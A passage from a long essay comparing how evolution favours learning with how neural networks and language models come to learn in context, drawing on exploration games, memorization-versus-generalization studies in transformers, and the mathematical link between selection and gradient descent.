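where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ, as before, is the probability that a draw from it falls below a given value. For σp = 0.5 this is 0.5 × 0.0540 − 0.0228, or about 0.004. For σp = 2 it is 2 × 0.352 − 0.309, or about 0.40.

| Spread between lifetimes (σp) | Lifetime (T) | Chance that the uncertain lever is better | Most that perfect knowledge could gain | Average loss from one trial |
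|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 2% | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 2% | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 31% | 40 | 1 |

In the first row, the player would gain less from perfect knowledge than they lose on a single trial, so the best player never tries the uncertain lever. In the third row, the possible gain is 40 times the loss. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, two trials are best and leave the player about 33 ahead.

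The second row depends on the noise. With σl = 0.1, one trial is nearly conclusive and leaves an average profit of about 2.7. With σl = 0.5, no fixed number of trials is worthwhile, although the lifetime is ten times as long as in the first row. But the formula fixes the number of trials in advance. A player that makes one trial and continues only if the result is promising would still make a small profit on average, so the formula somewhat understates how often learning is worthwhile.

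Energy plays no part in this game, but not learning can still be the best strategy, because each trial uses up part of the lifetime and usually loses points. Learning can therefore put a network at a disadvantage even when computing does not.

Lange and Sprekeler meta-trained small recurrent networks to see whether they behave this way. Each network's weights stayed fixed within an episode, so it could learn about the levers only by carrying information forward in its activity. Its inputs were its previous action, the reward for that action and a clock. Lange and Sprekeler trained 400 networks across a grid of values of σp and σl, then tested them with an uncertain lever that was always the worse one and counted how often the networks pulled it.

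The networks fell into the two regimes that the formula predicts. Some explored and then settled on a lever, while others always chose the safe lever, even in episodes where the uncertain one was better. Networks with longer lifetimes learned in noisier games, as the theory also predicts.

Near the boundary, the outcome also depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on identical settings where learning was slightly better in theory, changing only the random starting point. Some never tried the uncertain lever, and the rest explored by widely varying amounts. Away from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved similarly. Near it, the calculated payoff peaks both at no exploration and at a moderate amount, and gradient descent can settle on either peak. The training schedule may have contributed, since it gave later rewards little weight early in training, when a network's tendency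 to explore would have been forming.

Natural selection can get stuck in a similar way. When Kozielska and Weissing started with random networks, learning brought no benefit at first, and the learning period could shrink to zero before the networks improved. They had to fix the period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations. In both cases, learning may not appear even when it would be beneficial.

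A second experiment used a maze of 36 squares with three kinds of reward. The smallest was always in the same place. The medium reward could be in any of 5 places and the largest in any of 11, and both moved between episodes. Networks trained with short lifetimes repeatedly went straight to the small reward. With longer lifetimes they first searched for the medium reward, and with the longest lifetimes they searched for the largest reward. They also switched to the small reward when there was too little time left to reach a better one.

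These experiments support the third prediction's claim about change between lifetimes, but they don't test its claim about change within a lifetime, because μ and the rewards' positions stayed fixed throughout each episode. Kozielska and Weissing also kept conditions constant within a generation. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that in a changing environment, the time for which conditions stay correlated would play the role of the lifetime, but they did not test this. The evidence on change within a lifetime still comes mainly from theory and from fruit flies.

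### What is a lifetime for a language model?

In the lever game, a network remembers what it learns and earns reward over the same T pulls. For a language model, these two periods can differ, and three different spans could count as its lifetime.

The first is the training episode, one attempt at a task with a reward that covers only that attempt. Suppose a coding agent could spend 5,000 tokens working out how a project's tests are organised, and this would save 1,000 tokens on every later bug. A length penalty discourages the investigation if each training episode contains only one bug, but with 50 bugs per episode, the investigation saves as many tokens as it used after the first five. The episode therefore determines how much exploration training rewards.

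The second is the context window. A model with a million-token window could in principle learn from a very long stretch of work. But if its training episodes were short, training has not rewarded it for early sacrifices that bring benefits only much later. The window is more like an animal's maximum lifespan than the length of time its ancestors actually lived.

The third candidate for a lifetime is the whole deployment, the months during which people use the model. It is usually a poor match, because the weights are fixed and nothing the model works out in one conversation is available in the next. A deployment then resembles a very large number of short lives with identical genes. If an operator saves notes and supplies them in later conversations, the lifetime becomes longer, because the model can use what it worked out earlier. If the developer instead uses the conversations to train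 a successor, the improvement is stored in the successor's weights and works more like inheritance.

The training episode is the best choice of lifetime for predicting how a model will behave, because it shaped the weights. People may then use the model over a much longer span. Lange and Sprekeler tested this kind of mismatch in the maze. The further the test lifetime was from the training lifetime, in either direction, the lower the reward per step. Networks trained for short lives kept collecting the small reward even when they had time to find a better one. If language models behave similarly, one trained on short tasks would explore too little at the start of a long project, and one trained only on long tasks might investigate too much before a short one. This is an extrapolation from recurrent networks with at most 256 hidden units, and a language model may also have learned sensible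 habits of investigation from human-written text.

Pretraining is different because the model doesn't choose what it sees. The next token of a training document is the same whatever the model predicted, so the model has no reason to sacrifice points to explore. The only drawback of learning from the context is that it uses some of the network's limited capacity. It is also useful because, for example, the name of the main character differs from one novel to another but stays the same for hundreds of pages. Learning is favoured when things vary between lifetimes but persist within them, as the name does. The third prediction therefore gives good reason to expect in-context learning from pretraining, even when energy use isn't penalised.

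### A fixed training set and a drifting world

An evolving population experiences its environments one after another. If conditions change slowly, mutation and selection can adjust the inborn response each time, as they did in the simulations where a small change came every 100 generations. Training usually mixes its examples, so a single step can include texts from different places and decades. Because the weights can't adapt to each set of conditions in turn, the model has to learn a compromise or learn to infer from context which conditions apply.

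As a result, the same variety favours learning more strongly in a shuffled training set than in a slowly drifting environment. The lever game is an extreme case, with a new mean in every episode. The equivalent for an evolving population would be an environment that changes every generation.

Slow change doesn't rule out learning, however. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) used learning theory to study populations whose environment stays the same for longer than one lifetime. An individual gains nothing from being able to adjust to conditions it will never meet. They found that useful flexible responses can evolve anyway, as a by-product of selection for different functions in different environments, provided organisms keep some flexibility until the next change. Training a network on one dataset after another could in principle have a similar effect, though it could also overwrite what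 the network learned earlier.

Training on a fixed dataset can also present the same example many times, which no natural environment does. If a network sees the same lever games over and over, it could store which lever is better in each one and never explore. How varied the games must be before learning a procedure works better than storing answers depends on how much the network can store.

The environment also keeps changing after training ends. When conditions changed in the simulations by Kozielska and Weissing, populations without learning suddenly chose food much less well, then recovered over the following generations. A deployed model with fixed weights can't recover this way. If the head of a company changes after training, the weights still make the old name more likely, and the model can get the new one right only from its context. In terms of the food calculation, b falls over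 time, so learning within the context becomes more valuable. But users get this benefit after training, and it doesn't affect the weights. A model will be good at overriding what it stored only if its training examples already contained such conflicts, for instance texts from different years that name different people as head of the same company.

### What longer contexts should change

The lever game suggests that longer episodes should make learning worthwhile in more situations. With σp = 0.5, raising T from 100 to 1,000 raises the possible gain from 0.4 to 4. Exploration can never be worthwhile at the shorter length, but it can be at the longer one if the payoffs are not too noisy. A model trained on longer episodes should therefore investigate more at the start and attempt more difficult discoveries, but spend a smaller share of its time doing so, as the longer-lived individuals did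 in simulations by Kozielska and Weissing. Enlarging an existing model's context window should have less effect, because its weights were still trained on shorter episodes.

The benefit of extra length also depends on whether earlier material stays relevant. *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* points out that when conditions are stable for life, an animal should learn early and then become less flexible with age. When they change within a lifetime, it should often give recent cues more weight than old ones. A model that helps with one program all day faces stable conditions. If the user switches to a different program at noon, what the model learned in the morning about file names and conventions can mislead it, so a million-token context can amount to several short lifetimes. In the foraging model of Eliassen and colleagues, learning rules with a short memory also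 did better when food levels changed over time and patch information was accurate.

More time does not help much either if trials are uninformative. Kozielska and Weissing found that learning evolved less readily when only a small range of foods was nutritious, probably because most samples were worthless and gave little indication of where the good food was. They had expected learning to matter more in that case, since mistakes would lose more energy. An agent told only "wrong" after each of many attempts is in a similar position, and a longer episode may not make its exploration worthwhile.

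It also matters whether a model can tell how much time it has left. The networks in the maze had a clock, so they could explore early and stop taking risks near the end. Chatbot users rarely say whether a question will be their only one or the first of fifty, so the model can rely only on the typical length of its training episodes or on hints in the conversation.

The fourth prediction, that longer lives favour learning, thus holds in the lever game and the maze, and for the amount of learning in the evolved networks. Biological models give conflicting results, so it should not be treated as a law, but the model by Liedtke and Fromhage and the one reported by the Complexity Science Hub rest on particular assumptions about what learning improves or what share of an animal's total costs it accounts for. The prediction is best supported when the main cost of learning is the time and reward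 lost to exploration, as is usually the case in networks trained by reinforcement learning. For language models it is still an inference, and the relevant length should be that of the training episode.

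## When does one general procedure replace many stored answers?

A longer life gives an animal more time to use what it learns and exposes it to more kinds of situations. Dridi and Lehmann's model shows when this variety makes learning worthwhile for an animal that can't store a response to every situation.

### Ten slots and a hundred situations

In the model, an animal meets one situation after another and chooses an action each time. There are S possible situations, each with its own correct action. The animal's memory has m slots, each linking one situation to one action. Selection sets g, the number of slots that hold inborn responses. The other m − g slots start empty. The animal fills them with situations it meets during its life, and forgets any that don't come up again within m − g encounters.

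The average payoff per encounter is

f(g) = (g/S) × πC + (1 − g/S) × [PL × πL + (1 − PL) × πU].

The animal has an inborn response in a share g/S of all encounters, and in each of these it earns πC, the payoff for the correct action. In the remaining encounters, it still has a learned response stored with probability PL, and then earns πL. Otherwise it picks an action at random and earns πU on average. Dridi and Lehmann assume that a learned response is at least as good as a guess but no better than an inborn one, so the only weakness of inborn responses is that there may be too few of them.

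The recall probability PL is zero when inborn responses fill every slot, and it rises as more slots become free. If PL did not depend on the number of free slots, selection would fill every slot with an inborn response and learning would never evolve.

Suppose an animal has 10 slots, and an inborn response earns 1, a learned one earns 0.8 and a guess earns 0.5. One such animal has 10 inborn responses. Another has none, and has a 0.9 probability of recalling its current situation.

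| Possible situations | Payoff with 10 inborn responses | Payoff with 10 learned slots |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

With 12 situations, the inborn responses cover 10/12 of encounters, and the animal earns (10/12) × 1 + (2/12) × 0.5 = 0.92. With 100 situations, they cover only a tenth, and it earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The learner earns 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 in both environments, so it does better than the animal with inborn responses when there are at least 19 situations.

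The learner does this well only because the example fixes its recall at 0.9. In the model, situations come in blocks, such as the foods, rivals and predators at one feeding site. If each block has five situations and the block rarely changes, an animal with 10 free slots recalls about 89% of what it meets. If all 100 situations are mixed together, the chance that the present one also came up in the last 10 encounters is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The learner then earns 0.53, slightly less than the animal with inborn responses. Learning therefore does best when an animal meets many situations over its life but only a few in each block, because it can reuse its slots for each new block.

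Variety also makes it easier for learning to get started. A mutant that gives up one inborn response for one learned slot spreads when

PL × [S − (m − 1)] × (πL − πU) > πC − πU,

where PL is now the chance that the same situation comes up twice in a row. With the payoffs above and 12 situations, that chance must exceed 56%. With 100 situations, 2% is enough.

The model gives the animal no long-term memory, which makes learning look worse than it is. Other simplifications favor learning, since the ability to learn takes up no slots and the model doesn't describe how the animal finds the right action. Dridi and Lehmann found that in many simulated environments the best animal had no inborn responses. They accept that such animals arguably don't exist, and infer that learned responses are usually well below the best possible. They suggest testing whether species that range widely, perceive fine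 detail or live long are better learners.

### Known urns and new urns

A trained network can also store answers in its weights or work them out from its context. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied when each happens in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained small transformers on only D tasks drawn from a much larger family, with D between 4 and 4,096.

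In their simplest setting, each task is an urn with its own proportions of coloured balls. The network receives a series of draws from one urn, without a label, and predicts the next colour. Wurgaft and colleagues compared its predictions with those of two ideal strategies. The memorizing predictor stores the proportions in all D training urns. It uses the draws to work out how probable each urn is, then averages the urns' proportions with those probabilities as weights. The generalizing predictor stores nothing about particular urns and estimates the probability of a colour as

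(draws of that colour + 1) / (all draws + number of colours).

Suppose the balls are red or blue and there were only two training urns, one 90% red and the other 10% red. After three reds and one blue, the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.89, and the generalizing predictor gives it 0.67. If the draws came from the 90% urn, the memorizing predictor is already almost exactly right. But if they came from a new urn that is 60% red, then after 60 reds in 100 draws the memorizing predictor puts almost all its weight on the 90% urn and gives red a probability of 0.90, while the generalizing predictor gives it 0.60. Further draws from the new urn would not correct the memorizing predictor's error.

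The other two settings follow the same pattern. In linear regression, each task is a hidden set of coefficients, and the network must predict an output from examples of inputs and outputs. The generalizing predictor fits coefficients to the examples, while the memorizing predictor identifies which of the D sets of coefficients from training matches them. In classification, each task is a labeled item. The network can recall the item's label from training or copy it from a matching item in the context.

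In all three settings, every training sequence comes from one of the D tasks, so the memorizing predictor has the lower training loss. Training never rewards a network for handling a new task, so it is puzzling that networks learn the general solution.

### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this with simplicity bias. They treat a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, with weights that depend on the log-odds of memorizing over generalizing:

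log-odds = a × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. The exponent 1 − α is below 1, so each extra step adds less than the one before. ΔK is the extra complexity of the memorizing predictor. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues ran each predictor's code and data through file-compression programs and took the smallest result. The generalizing predictor needs only a few lines of code, while the memorizing predictor also needs a table of all D tasks, so its complexity grows with D.

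As an invented example, let a × ΔL be 0.2, α be 0.5 and ΔK be 20. After 2,500 steps, the log-odds are 0.2 × 50 − 20 = −10, and the network generalizes almost completely. After 10,000 steps they are zero, and the two predictors have equal weight. After 40,000 steps they are +20, and the network memorizes. If more tasks doubled ΔK to 40, the network would switch to memorizing at 40,000 steps instead of 10,000. More tasks also make the two predictors' outputs more alike, which shrinks ΔL and delays the switch further.

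The trained networks behaved this way. After the same number of training steps, networks trained on few tasks memorized, while those trained on many generalized. With an intermediate number of tasks, networks generalized first and memorized later, which researchers call transient generalization. Networks with wider inner layers also memorized more, and the complexity penalty that best fitted them fell exponentially as width increased.

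Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three constants (a, α and an exponent that sets how strongly file size counts) to 80% of the combinations of tasks and training steps, and tested the formula on the rest. It accounted for almost all the variation in the regression networks' predictions (R² of 0.97) and matched the networks in the other settings about as closely. It was less accurate for very long training. Networks with 128 tasks or fewer were trained for 100,000 steps, those with 256 tasks for 2 million and those with 512 for 10 million. In the two longest runs, the networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than the formula predicted, so its timing of the switch was wrong.

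### A race, then a limit on storage

The formula describes a network's behaviour without reference to its weights. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside networks that can make the same switch. They used Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Each chain had 10 states, so a table of 100 probabilities defined it. Early in training, two-layer transformers ignored the order of the states and predicted each one according to how often it had appeared so far. Their later behaviour depended on the number of training chains.

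| Training chains | Later course of training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The network memorizes the chains and never learns the best general solution |
| Between about 94 and 7,000 | The best general solution appears abruptly, and memorizing later replaces it |
| More than about 7,000 | The general solution remains |

The general solution relies on an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. The memorizing circuit instead condenses the whole sequence into a task vector, a list of numbers that identifies which training chain the sequence came from, and a later layer turns this vector into that chain's probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues replaced one chain's task vector with another's, the network's predictions followed the second chain.

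The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorizing takes longer as the number grows. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by slowing only the general circuit's learning, which roughly doubled the threshold. Separately, they sped up memorizing by giving the network the identity of each chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold. Neither change made the network larger. Near the threshold, a network's random starting point determined whether it formed the induction head early or never, much as chance determined whether networks explored near the boundary in the lever game.

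The upper threshold seems to reflect a limit on storage, but Gibson and colleagues did not observe it directly, because their networks' loss was still falling slowly when training ended. They measured how long the general solution lasted with different numbers of chains and extrapolated to the number at which it would last forever. They also estimated the threshold from the share of chains that the networks memorized, which gave about 5,000 chains.

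Researchers built a stripped-down version of the memorizing circuit to find out what limits the number of chains it can store. Removing one layer from the part that turns the task vector into probabilities cut that number by a factor of ten. The number also grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector. So a modest change in a network's design can greatly change how many chains it can store.

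### How an animal's slots differ from a network's weights

In both cases, a stored answer is better wherever it applies, and the general method works in more situations. But a network usually has far more room to store answers. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-family models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or roughly 675 megabytes for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a much lower figure of about 0.8 bits per parameter for the transformers it studies. Both papers find that storage rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

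More storage favours stored answers in the biological model too, just as wider networks memorize more. With 80 slots and 100 situations, an animal with 80 inborn responses earns 0.90. An animal that relies only on learning can't earn more than 0.8, because that is all a learned response earns. If situations come in blocks of five that rarely change, the best split is about 70 slots for inborn responses and 10 for learned ones, which earns 0.93. The extra slots go almost entirely to inborn responses.

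The penalty for storing an answer has a different source in networks than in animals, however. In an animal, a slot that holds an inborn response can't hold a learned one, and losing the learned response reduces fitness. The networks trained on a little over 94 chains had room for thousands, but they still learned the general solution first because it formed sooner. So a network can learn a general procedure without being short of storage, and the complexity penalty in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula describes how training proceeds, not a quantity the network uses up.

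The general solution is also less stable in a network than in an animal. In Dridi and Lehmann's model, the animal's payoff includes every situation for which it has no inborn response, so the benefit of learning lasts as long as the environment stays the same. A network's training loss covers only the D training tasks, and the memorizing predictor does better on those. With enough storage and training, the network therefore switches to memorizing, which improves its results on the training tasks but worsens them on new tasks.

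Part of this contrast comes from the biological model's assumption that inborn responses are correct from the start. A real population would have to evolve them one at a time. Learners might then do well at first but lose their advantage as inborn responses accumulated, which would look more like transient generalization.

Morris and colleagues found what looks like the opposite order. They trained hundreds of language models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the models memorized until their capacity was full and only then began to generalize. But they compared datasets of increasing size, whereas transient generalization appears when a network trains for longer on the same set of tasks. They also measured stored information about particular training text, not stored tasks. The two findings are compatible because in both, networks tend to generalize when the material exceeds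 their storage and can memorize when they have storage to spare.

### Is simplicity the right explanation?

Some researchers accept that networks move from general to stored solutions but dispute that a preference for short programs explains it. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, studied a version of the urn problem in which topics are the urns and words are the balls. They regard the account by Wurgaft and colleagues as a description of behaviour because it needs fitted constants. They derived the timing of the switch from the data alone.

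The argument depends on how many values a learner has to estimate. With a vocabulary of 32 words and 512 topics, the general rule maps word counts to predictions using 32 × 32 = 1,024 values, while the stored solution needs a table of 512 × 32 = 16,384. The error from limited data is roughly the number of values divided by twice the number of training tokens, so the general rule becomes accurate with about a sixteenth of the data the stored solution needs. The stored solution replaces the general rule once the training tokens clearly outnumber the entries in its table. One-layer transformers matched both predictions without any fitted constants.

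On this account, a simple solution appears early because it takes little data to identify. The same ambiguity arose in Binz and Endres's gambling game, where limited storage and limited experience had the same mathematical effect. Cagnetta and Christensen also object to the word "memorizing", because the network stores the underlying topics rather than the training documents. They conclude that the general solution must eventually disappear as training data on a fixed set of topics grows, unless something limits the network's size or its training.

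Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, go further and dispute that there are two competing solutions. They studied linear regression with kernel machines, which combine a fixed set of functions and cannot build new circuits. As the amount of data grew, these machines first learned the average of the training tasks, then something close to the general solution, and finally the training tasks themselves. The paper also shows mathematically that the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorizing one, so a model that generalizes has not finished fitting its training data.

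They also argue that more tasks help a model generalize only because a larger sample more closely resembles the distribution the tasks come from. They draw each task from a bell curve in several dimensions, which is completely described by its average and spread. A finite sample has other features by chance, such as lopsidedness or unusually heavy tails, and a model memorizes by learning these. To separate the effect of this resemblance from the number of tasks, Turnbull and Simon trained a network with fixed random features on only four evenly arranged tasks. It generalized almost perfectly to new tasks and had not memorized the four after a billion training samples. A table of four tasks is very short, so under the file-size measure of complexity it would be easy to memorize, although Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their constants to transformers rather than this kind of network.

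A second experiment used ordinary 12-layer transformers and 256 tasks. When Turnbull and Simon adjusted the tasks to remove their heavy or light tails, the networks kept generalizing throughout training. When they removed the tails only partly, the networks memorized later than those trained on an ordinary sample. Counting tasks is therefore not enough to measure diversity. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) instead defines diversity by the structure that tasks share. In its analysis, a network first learns the shared structure, then learns the differences between tasks much faster, and can then handle tasks that could not have appeared in training.

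Gibson and colleagues' networks built two different circuits, and the general one appeared suddenly, so a single, gradually improving solution is unlikely to explain every case. Turnbull and Simon studied linear regression and left nonlinear problems and natural language to later work. Their kernel machines show that transient generalization can occur without competing circuits, but circuits may still compete in networks that have both. In all these accounts, training finds a simpler solution first and then fits the training tasks more closely. The accounts differ in whether "simple" means a short program, few quantities to estimate, or a low-order approximation.

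Most of the experiments also used small networks on artificial problems. The transformers of Wurgaft and colleagues represented each token with 64 numbers and learned only two main strategies. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) also uses a deliberately small setting, but presents some evidence that its findings may also hold in larger ones. Turnbull and Simon used a deeper network, but only for regression. Morris and colleagues used far larger models and real text, but measured how much text the models stored, not whether the models handled new tasks with stored answers or a general method. None of these experiments tracked the switch between stored answers and a general method in a large language model trained on ordinary text.

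### Does the prediction hold?

The fifth prediction is that a general procedure replaces stored responses when there are more situations than the learner can store responses for. In Dridi and Lehmann's model, this prediction holds as long as situations recur soon enough for the animal to use what it has learned. The evidence from networks supports the same pattern. Training on more tasks led to general solutions in all three of Wurgaft and colleagues' settings and in the Markov chains. Similarly, *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports that the loss on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many. It is less certain that the general solution becomes permanent once storage runs out, because that claim is extrapolated from two-layer networks.

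Networks can also depart from the prediction by learning a general procedure long before they run out of storage, or by later losing it if they have enough storage and keep training on the same tasks. What a network will do therefore depends not only on the number of situations and the size of the store, but also on how long it trains, how much data it gets on each task and how irregular the set of tasks is.

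This suggests that a large language model would use both stored answers and general methods. Common questions appear often enough in training for the model to store their answers. Answers to rare questions compete for limited storage, so the model is more likely to use a general method for them. For example, a model might recall 7 × 8 but calculate 4,817 × 236. Testing it only on questions like those in its training data would not show which it was doing, because stored answers work best on those questions.

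## Does it matter that evolution selects individuals while training adjusts one set of weights?

The animals in Dridi and Lehmann's model and the transformers trained on many tasks both acquired general methods, but through different processes. Selection acted on whole animals, favoring those that left more offspring, whereas gradient descent made repeated small adjustments to all the weights of a single network. If this difference didn't matter, biologists' predictions would apply to networks wherever the payoffs matched. The two processes can be very close mathematically, but only under conditions that real evolution doesn't meet.

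### Mutation and selection can follow the slope

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, trained networks without calculating a gradient. They added a small random number to every weight at once, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and measured how the loss changed. If the loss fell, they kept the mutated network. If it rose, they kept the mutant with probability

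e^(−β × rise in loss),

where β sets how strictly selection rejects worse mutants.

Mutations that raise the loss are as common as mutations that lower it, but some of the harmful ones fail, and more of them fail where the slope is steep. So on average each weight drifts downhill:

average change per mutation = −(βσ²/2) × slope of the loss.

This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. The match is exact only in the limit of very small mutations, and each run also has random noise. If the slope is 2, σ is 0.01 and β is 10, the weight drifts downhill by 0.001 per mutation on average, while the noise in one mutation is ten times as large. After 100 mutations, the drift and the noise are both about 0.1. If the slope stays the same for 10,000 mutations, the drift is 10 and the noise is only 1.

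Whitelam and colleagues also considered the strictest case, in which no mutant with a higher loss survives. The average movement still follows the gradient, but its length no longer depends on the slope's steepness. They tested this on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, which had to reproduce a sine curve. The average of 100 mutated networks was essentially the same as the network produced by gradient descent. With looser selection, single runs looked little like gradient descent, and only the average of 1,000 runs matched it.

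This procedure needs only one network that mutates and sometimes reverts, not a population. Arthur (2026) makes a similar point about living things in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. He argues that adaptation needs random variation, states that persist for different lengths of time, and enough continuity for gains to accumulate. Reproducing populations are one way to meet these conditions, and he counts neural networks among the other examples.

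### What the equivalence assumes

Natural selection involves offspring, inheritance and competition, which a single mutating network lacks. Other derivations include more of these features, and each relies on its own assumptions.

| Process | Assumptions about fitness | Assumptions about mutation and inheritance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mutating network (Whitelam and colleagues) | Fixed loss, and an acceptance rule borrowed from physics | Very small mutations of every weight, no population | Gradient descent plus noise |
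| A parent with two offspring, one of which survives | Fixed score, and the better offspring is more likely to survive | Continuous genome of fixed length, very small mutations equally likely in every direction, no sex | Steps that follow the gradient on average, with a length that can depend on its steepness |
| A large asexual population (Grimmer) | Fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is, but may change between generations | Blind bell-curve mutations, little variation within the lineage being followed, and a fixed rule for random drift | Gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness, plus drift |

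The last row comes from Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, who starts from the equations of population genetics. For a lineage with little variation,

change in the average genotype = variance × slope of log fitness + random drift.

The variance serves as the step size, because selection can act only on differences that exist. Grimmer shows that many optimizers that engineers use fit this equation with the right amount of added noise. Engineers usually shrink the step size as training goes on, and in Grimmer's account this corresponds to following an ever smaller part of a lineage, which adds drift. Increases in the step size are limited, because mutation supplies new variation only at a certain rate. Adam, a popular optimizer for neural networks, fits only after a change to its momentum term, which carries the direction of earlier steps into the present one.

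Grimmer objects that the temperature-like quantity β in the work of Whitelam and colleagues has no counterpart in genetics. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, an earlier paper by Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, does start from a genetic model and derives the ordinary form of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the loss from a small sample of examples at each step.

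Real species break most of these assumptions. DNA has four discrete letters, many organisms reproduce sexually, and an animal's success often depends on what others do. Evolution with sexual reproduction can still match gradient descent. If genes mix thoroughly through the population, mutations are tiny and the fitness function stays fixed, each mutation spreads or disappears independently of the others, and the population again follows the fitness gradient on average.

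The noise also differs, and this affects which mechanisms last. In ordinary training the noise comes from the sample of examples, so a weight that no example uses changes only through weight decay. Mutation disturbs every weight, whether or not it matters. In the numerical example above, an unused weight would drift by about 1 after 10,000 mutations, easily enough to ruin a mechanism it belonged to. Evolution can therefore lose an elaborate mechanism that has fallen out of use even if it takes no energy to maintain, as may have happened with the cavefish's eyes, while a network can keep an unused mechanism until other training overwrites it.

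### Finding out which part helped

Selection and gradient descent can follow the same slope at different speeds. Selection depends only on how the whole organism fared. A rabbit may escape a fox because of good ears, strong legs or luck, and its genes gain the same advantage in each case. Gradient descent works out how much each weight contributed to the error, a task computer scientists call credit assignment. This takes about as much arithmetic as running the network a few times, however many weights it has.

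In the strictest version of the procedure by Whitelam and colleagues, the average progress downhill is 0.4σ per mutation. With 7,489 weights, a typical mutation moves about 87σ, so nearly all of the movement is sideways. Sideways movement risks damaging something that already works, so mutations must be smaller when there are more weights. On a perfectly round, bowl-shaped loss, even the best mutation size needs about 3.4 attempts per weight to halve the distance to the bottom, or roughly 26,000 attempts for the small network and 3.4 billion for one with a billion weights. A single gradient step of the right length reaches the bottom in either case.

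Real populations do better than one mutating network because they test many variants at once. Sex also helps by shuffling genes into new combinations, so a gene that helps in most of them spreads even if some of its carriers are unlucky. This is a slow form of credit assignment, but it cannot easily favor a change whose benefit is smaller than the effects of chance.

Gradient descent should find mechanisms with many finely adjusted parts more easily, while selection should more often settle for a rule with a few parts that each have a large effect. This difference doesn't depend on how much energy a mechanism uses. An animal might follow a simple rule because evolution never found a better mechanism, while a network trained on the same problem might find it.

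Neither evolution nor training easily finds complex mechanisms unless partial progress is rewarded. Arthur illustrates this with a lock, adapted from the biologist Richard Dawkins, that has 23 letter wheels and opens on a line from *Hamlet*. If only the complete phrase counts, a random search needs about 10³² tries, or 10²⁵ years at one per second. If each correct letter stays in place, his formulas give about 96 tries, or 576 if the letters count only in a set order. Arthur argues that selection can build something complex in a reasonable time, even with a population of one, as long as it can keep intermediate gains.

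Gradient descent can also fail where a larger mutation would succeed. Suppose a mechanism has two parts of strength a and b, and its benefit is a × b. If both are zero, changing either one alone does nothing, so the gradient is zero and training leaves both at zero. A mutation that raises both to 0.1 brings a benefit of 0.01, which selection can act on. Engineers avoid this problem by starting from random weights, so few parts begin at exactly zero. But a mechanism whose parts all start out very weak will still develop slowly.

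Reinforcement learning shares some of evolution's difficulty in assigning credit. It rewards a language model's answer as a whole, so training makes every token in a better answer more probable, including the useless ones. The gradient still shows which weights produced each token, but not which tokens made the answer correct. The spread of useless tokens resembles genetic hitchhiking, in which a neutral mutation spreads because it sits close to a beneficial one. This effect offers another explanation for needless reasoning, besides the absence of a length penalty.

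### A narrow genome and a wide set of weights

Evolution and training also differ in what they pass on. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes in total. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so even if the entire genome described the brain's wiring, it would have only about 0.00006 bits for each connection. It must instead describe how to grow a brain that learns. Small brains are less constrained. The fruit fly's brain has roughly 50 million connections, and its genome could hold several bits for each. The wiring is much alike from one fly to the next.

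Training, by contrast, sets every weight in the finished network. A genome that can hold little information favours whatever takes little space to describe, as does the penalty on storage in Binz and Endres's gambling experiments. This could be a crude reflex or a general way of learning, but not a long list of particular answers. Large networks face a much weaker limit, so they are under less pressure to develop a general way of learning instead of storing knowledge.

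Pope (2023) bases his argument on this difference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that AI capabilities will leap ahead suddenly, as human capabilities did. Pope describes evolution as two nested processes, in which animals learn during their lives and selection slightly changes the mix of genes between generations. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. He estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, assuming two per second, for each step of selection. Human abilities jumped once culture let people pass on part of what they had learned. Pope argues that AI developers have no reason to create such an imbalance between learning and selection, since they put nearly all their computing into one network and keep what it learns.

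For a language model, the proportions are reversed. A model trained on ten trillion tokens has seen ten million times as much text in training as a million-token context can hold. Most of its abilities should therefore be in its weights, with in-context learning as a supplement. But Pope's contrast is weaker after training ends, because what a model learns in a conversation is usually lost, much as what an animal learns is lost when it dies.

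Biologists and psychologists disagree about how much evolution leaves to learning. In the discussion that CuriousApe11 started, Steven Byrnes noted that Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give learning within a lifetime a smaller role than he does. The more behaviour is inborn, the more closely evolution resembles training.

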